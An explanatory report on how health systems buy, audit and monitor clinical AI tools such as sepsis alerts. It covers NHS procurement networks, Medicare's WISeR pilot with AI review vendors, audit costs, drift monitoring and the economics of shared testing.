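Vendors did adapt to buyers after winning contracts. Their staff joined regular project meetings to get the software working with local systems, and preparation could include training the tool on example data from a trust to suit that setting. Many trusts then ran the software in the background before clinicians used it. A buyer can get this help more easily while the vendor is still trying to get its product into use.

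Losing vendors had leverage too, because their queries slowed contracting. Every network received these queries, which ranged from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. Contracting also slowed because the networks had no authority to sign for their members. Some networks named one trust to lead, and in others each trust arranged its own contract. *Digital Health*'s "It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study" puts the delay in contracting at four to ten months.

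Pooled buying could not make up for uncertainty about what the software would achieve. Eight of the ten networks wanted it to move urgent scans up the queue. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that, in a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, this did not significantly shorten the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis. Prioritisation did speed up one part of the process, but the trial left the rest of patients' care unchanged, so the time saved may have been lost in a later queue. A vendor could therefore supply what a network asked for without getting patients diagnosed sooner.

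### Medicare's pilot with AI vendors

Medicare has a different kind of power over the AI companies in its WISeR pilot because it pays them. The companies review requests to approve certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine, before patients receive them. The pilot covers payment review, so it doesn't show whether a bedside tool such as a sepsis alert works. But a slow or wrong decision can still delay treatment. A lawsuit has also made many of the contracts and letters public, which is rare for AI purchasing.

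The pilot began in six states in January 2026 and is due to last until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gave vendors 72 hours to answer a request. CMS warned in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that missing this deadline would lead to corrective action.

On 27 October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 further pages of records. They include letters sent to four of the six vendors in the first three months. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) quotes these letters in some detail.

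| Vendor and state | Letter | What CMS complained about | Vendor's reply in the released records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Accepted responsibility; had fixed most causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems; was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
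| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None |

The four letters varied in severity, and the released batch includes both requests for information and demands for corrective action. Innovaccer got the harshest letter, with a demand for a corrective plan and a threat to withhold payment. Virtix later had to produce a plan too because it had missed the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

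The pressure had mixed results. Genzeon and Zyter both reported improvements, though these are the companies' own accounts. Innovaccer still had unfinished or untested features in April, according to EFF, the digital rights group that obtained the records. After its first warning, Virtix still had problems serious enough to need a formal plan.

CMS caused some of the trouble itself. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software would not be fully working or tested in time, and blamed changing requirements and too little time for testing with providers. CMS kept to the start date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A buyer that insists on a deadline despite such a warning has weak grounds for complaint when the product isn't finished.

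The payment terms also weaken CMS's influence over vendors. Vendors earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they deny requests, although they lose the payment for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal. EFF found that a low quality score cuts a vendor's pay by only 5% to 10%.

CMS's routine penalty for poor quality could be too small to outweigh a vendor's incentive to deny. Suppose a vendor would earn $1 million from careful reviews. If careless reviews produce 20% more denials, and patients get a quarter of the extra ones overturned, its earnings rise to $1.15 million. After the maximum 10% cut for poor quality, it keeps $1.035 million, which is $35,000 more than it would have earned from careful reviews. CMS does require a clinician to review every denial, and it can threaten to withhold payment altogether, as it did with Innovaccer.

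Most of the complaints in the letters were about lateness and paperwork. These are easy to prove because CMS can compare the time of a request with the time of the answer, whereas a clinician has to read the patient's file to show that a denial was wrong. The letter to Virtix questioned its pattern of denials, but Parker Poe notes that the formal action against the company concerned its operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

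The NHS networks had the most power before they signed, when 16 vendors wanted the work, while CMS had the most afterwards because it still controlled the payments. A US hospital buying a separate sepsis alert could use both methods on a smaller scale by inviting several bids and holding back part of the fee until the alert passes a silent trial. If the alert is already part of its record system, the hospital has no rival bids and no separate fee to hold back. It may have more influence if it agrees on one test with the vendor's other customers and they publish the results together.

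## Which hospitals can afford to check, before and after purchase

Many hospitals lack the staff to test an alert. Paige Nong's team analysed the 2023 hospital survey and found more local testing at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. It makes sense that hospitals that build models test more, because a team that can build a model has most of the skills needed to test one. But 24% of hospitals used only models from their record-system vendor.

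### Who tests and who doesn't

Chang and colleagues' figures for 2024 show how wide the gaps are. The last column below combines these figures to estimate the share of all hospitals in each group that use predictive AI but don't report testing most of it for accuracy.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Users that test most or all models for accuracy | Users that monitor most or all models | All hospitals using mostly untested AI |
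|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 21% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 38% | 22% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 21% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 61% | 21% |

Here "mostly untested" includes hospitals that tested only some of their models and those that answered "don't know".

Independent hospitals test their predictive AI less than system hospitals do, but they also use it less, so about one hospital in five in each group uses mostly untested AI. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, independent ones are more than twice as likely to leave most of it untested (59% against 24%), but they are less than half as likely to use any. Since about 70% of all hospitals belong to systems, roughly 70% of those using mostly untested AI do too. Help aimed only at small independent hospitals would therefore miss most of the hospitals using mostly untested AI.

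Independent hospitals are falling further behind on testing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of system hospitals that tested most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals, the share went from 44% to 41%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Small hospitals are also catching up in their use of AI, at least for generative tools that write text. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025 critical access hospitals were about 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, with no clear difference for generative AI. Small hospitals are therefore adopting tools such as AI scribes, whose errors are especially hard to count.

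Money explains only part of the gap. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, Nong's team suggested that some hospitals may skip testing because they underestimate the possible harm or think testing isn't required.

### What it costs to check one tool

Few organisations have published the cost of checking a model. One of the most detailed accounts is *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), which describes an audit at Stanford of two models, one made by Epic and the other by Stanford. Both predict which patients may die within about a year, so that doctors can discuss with those patients what care they want.

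Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year (two years in primary care) and compared the answers with the models' predictions. It calculated that it needed answers for 176 patients in primary care, 66 on general hospital wards and 19 on cancer wards. It then compared results by sex, age, race and ethnicity.

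The audit took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. On the general wards, Epic's model flagged 20% of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors, while Stanford's flagged 69%. Epic's model had a higher trigger score, which accounts for part of this gap. The doctors could also see the Stanford model's flags when they said whether a patient's death would surprise them, which may have made that model look better.

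At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, including benefits, the audit would have cost $11,500, or $5,750 per model. That is cheap partly because both models were already running and Stanford had people who knew how to test them.

Getting a model running costs far more. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, cite a 2017 estimate of nearly $220,000 for one model at one institution. According to *Machine Learning in Health Care*, this covered developing, validating and integrating a tool that identified patients at high risk of dialysis. A hospital that buys a finished product avoids the development work but must pay the vendor.

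Hospitals also need staff to respond to a model's output. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* budgets for a quarter of a full-time nurse's hours to handle one model's alerts and educate patients, plus yearly technical audits, software updates and training. These are planning assumptions, since the model was not yet in use.

The highest figure is second-hand. CHAI's Brian Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that an unnamed hospital spends millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. If that means $2 million for five models, oversight costs $400,000 per model each year, about 70 times as much as one of Stanford's audits. The total may include committees, software and staff time that an audit leaves out, but without a breakdown, other hospitals can't tell how much of it they would need to spend.

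### The same work at two hospitals

The table applies both estimates to a hypothetical health system with 4,000 beds and 100 AI tools, and to a hypothetical independent hospital with 25 beds and five tools. It assumes one audit per tool every year.

| | System with 100 tools | Hospital with five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time at Stanford's rate | 5,750 hours | 288 hours |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $575,000 | $28,750 |
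| Cost per bed | $144 | $1,150 |
| Cost at $400,000 per tool | $40 million | $2 million |

At Stanford's rate, the large system would need about three full-time staff. That seems manageable, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) already has a dedicated team that monitors AI across its health system. At $400,000 per tool, the large system would have to check most of its tools much less thoroughly. For example, it could spend 300 hours a year on each of its 15 riskiest tools and 20 hours on each of the other 85, for a total of $620,000.

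The small hospital pays eight times as much per bed, because an audit takes about as long whether an alert covers 25 beds or 4,000. It needs only about 15% of a data scientist's time, and it is hard to hire someone for so few hours, so it would probably have to pay a consultant's higher rate. Its audit results would also be less certain, because it sees so few sepsis cases.

Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. That seems too pessimistic about Stanford or Mass General Brigham, but it is fair for a 25-bed hospital working alone.

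### How monitoring works

Hospitals have to pay for checks after purchase as well as before, because a tool can get worse once in use. At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, a routine check found that a model predicting deaths among cancer patients had become 7 percentage points worse during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss patients' wishes.

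*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford monitors its AI tools. Staff check whether each tool is running properly, is still accurate, and still benefits patients or clinicians. Each tool's plan sets out what to measure, when to review the results, who must act if the results change, and what they should do.

The hospital first needs a record of what the tool did. For a sepsis alert, this means storing each score, the time, the software version, whether an alert fired and how staff responded. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends also tracking incident reports, near misses, IT complaints, and changes to software or ward procedures. Senior clinicians and safety staff would review the results weekly or monthly, and again after any incident, update or sudden change in performance.

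Drift is a change over time in a model's data or performance. The easiest sign to measure is how often the alert fires, because nobody has to establish which patients had sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays a month and its alert normally flags 160 of them. The monthly count would usually vary by chance between about 137 and 183, so a count of 210 would be a good reason to investigate. The laboratory may have changed how it reports a result, or the hospital may have sicker patients.

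The 25-bed hospital might have 60 stays a month. It would expect about 10 of them to be flagged, but any number from 4 to 15 would be normal. The alert rate would have to rise by more than half before a single month's count looked unusual.

A steady alert rate doesn't prove that the alert is still accurate, so someone also has to review patients' records. If 20% of alerts are normally correct, a reviewer who checks 100 should find about 20 correct ones, and would find ten or fewer by chance less than 1% of the time. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to use tests like this, with known error rates and as few reviewed records as possible, because current monitoring is often manual and sporadic.

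Knowing the error rates matters more as the number of tools grows. A system that tracks four measures for each of 100 tools makes 400 comparisons a month. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false warning, staff will have about 20 to investigate each month. A stricter threshold for warnings would reduce that to about one, but it would take longer to detect a real decline.

**Acting on a breach.** A warning is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. IHI, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reports that some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. A plan for the sepsis alert might look like this:

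| Warning sign | Who acts | First response |
|---|---|---|
| No new scores for an hour | IT professional | Restore the data feed and tell wards to screen patients themselves |
| Fewer than 137 or more than 183 flagged stays in a month | Data scientist | Look for changes in the data, software or patients |
| Ten or fewer correct alerts among 100 reviewed | Clinical lead | Change the trigger score or pause the alert |
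| Nurses dismiss nearly every alert | Clinical lead | Ask nurses why, then review the alert's accuracy |

IHI warns that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor their tools comprehensively.

Some hospitals may use a second AI model to grade an AI scribe's notes so that reviewers do not have to read every one, but that model can also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly testing the grading model on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already judged. Clinicians should also review new cases, because the grader may do well on the old ones and still miss errors in the scribe's current notes.

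### Why a useful alert can look inaccurate

When clinicians respond to an alert, they can make it look less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 patients set off a sepsis alert, and 20 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. If clinicians treat the infections quickly and prevent sepsis in ten of those 20, the hospital will count only ten correct alerts. It will then measure a positive predictive value of 10%, when the true value is 20%.

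The alert also seems to miss a larger share of cases than it does. Suppose five other patients developed sepsis without setting it off. The alert then flagged 20 of the 25 patients who needed help, so its true sensitivity is 80%. But the records contain only 15 cases of sepsis, ten of them flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%.

If staff then start ignoring the alert, all 20 flagged patients develop sepsis, and the alert's measured accuracy rises. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement just as the alert stopped helping anyone. A vendor that retrained the model on the earlier records could also train it to classify patients whom doctors had saved as never having been in danger.

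To reduce this problem, the hospital should record what staff did after each alert and have clinicians judge whether the patient needed help at the time. The clinicians should also review some patients who never triggered an alert. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a clearer answer, but is hard to justify for a condition as dangerous as sepsis. Introducing the alert on different wards in random order would be easier to defend, and would still let the hospital compare outcomes on wards with and without it.

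### Why hospitals test too little

Even a hospital that can afford to test clinical AI may have little financial reason to. Sendak and colleagues point out that when insurers pay hospitals for each service, preventing sepsis can reduce a hospital's income because the hospital provides less treatment. A hospital that earns a fixed amount for a patient's care, or shares in any savings, has more to gain from a sepsis alert that works.

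Keeping results private makes the problem worse. Suppose 300 hospitals each lose $20,000 a year in nurses' time to a poor alert, and a test that would show the alert is poor costs $50,000. If hospitals look only one year ahead, none will pay for the test, even though together they lose $6 million a year. If they shared the cost of one test, each would pay about $167.

If the waste rose to $60,000 per hospital, the test would be worth buying, but each hospital would still do better to let another one pay for it. If the hospital that paid kept the result to itself, the other 299 would go on wasting money. Publishing the result would help them, but it would bring the testing hospital no extra income and could start a dispute with the vendor.

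This argument applies only to findings that carry over between hospitals. It makes sense to look for a general weakness in a model once, on behalf of everyone, but a mislabelled blood pressure reading at one hospital mostly affects that hospital.

### What the remedies have delivered

A shared public list of test results would directly address the problem of private testing, but CHAI dropped the network of labs that was meant to supply the results. Fierce Healthcare lists an AI outcomes registry among CHAI's other initiatives, though a registry can't help buyers much until somebody does the tests and agrees to publish the results.

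**Partnerships with larger centres.** The most encouraging evidence comes from hospitals that belong to systems. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 76% of those in systems tested most of it for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent ones. Sharing analysts probably helps, although systems also have more money and can count one test for several hospitals. A looser partnership could let independent hospitals share expertise without merging. Duke's innovation institute launched the Health AI Partnership in 2021. By the time Sendak and colleagues described it, the partnership had interviewed 85 leaders at nearly a dozen health systems and used what it learned to spread good practice. Such guidance is useful, but a hospital with no analyst also needs someone to do the testing.

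Hospitals and others in the health sector want the Department of Health and Human Services to support AI governance and help them evaluate tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI. Federal support might help, but these sources don't show that it has improved testing so far. The money would help more hospitals if it paid for analysts they could share.

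A vendor that pays for monitoring can spread the cost over all its customers. If monitoring an alert costs $500,000 a year and 500 hospitals use it, the vendor could recover the cost by charging each hospital $1,000 a year. But Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. Vendors also need data from hospitals to tell whether their tools' predictions were right. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift while hospitals check safety in everyday work, but warns that data held separately by each organisation may limit monitoring across them. Since a vendor has a reason to play down bad results, hospitals should be able to check a sample of its findings.

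Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, propose moving gradually from assurance labs to shared, automated testing software that hospitals can run themselves. Epic has started to offer such software, with code from two academic groups. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% of those with the leading vendor's record system tested most of it for accuracy, compared with 52% of those with other systems. Testing software may explain some of the difference, but the leading vendor's customers may also be larger and better staffed.

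Researchers have also built automated checks for commercial products whose inner workings hospitals can't see. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that estimates how uncertain an AI tool's reading of a brain scan is, which could help radiologists decide which readings to examine more closely. For language models, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes centrally monitoring the abilities that tools share. If 30 of a hospital system's 100 tools summarise records, one team could develop a common set of tests for all 30 instead of separate tests for each.

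Automation saves labour, but people still have to judge difficult cases and decide how to respond to warnings. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, questioned using one model to monitor another, asking, "How many more people are we going to need?"

### Could strict requirements harm small hospitals?

If every hospital had to run a full local test before using an alert, some small hospitals would give up useful software. Nong's team found that critical access hospitals, other rural hospitals and those serving very deprived areas were already less likely to use predictive models. A uniform requirement could widen that gap, and patients might die of sepsis that a reasonably good alert would have caught.

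Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* similarly warns that badly designed FDA rules could delay lifesaving products or add unnecessary costs. But it accepts that unpredictable AI poses real risks to patients, and proposes targeted, low-cost monitoring after release.

The objection is a convincing argument against making every hospital do the same amount of testing, but a much weaker one against requiring good evidence from some source. A small hospital could rely on a published test that included similar hospitals, then run a short silent trial. If no such test existed, the vendor could pay for one before selling to small hospitals.

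After that, the small hospital could name one person to record software updates, count alerts each month, and review 20 patient records every three months, including some from patients who never set off an alert. At 15 minutes a record and two hours a month for the other work, this would take 44 hours a year and cost $4,400 at the same $100 an hour. These checks could reveal a broken data feed, a surge in false alarms or a run of missed cases, but they would not measure the alert's sensitivity precisely.
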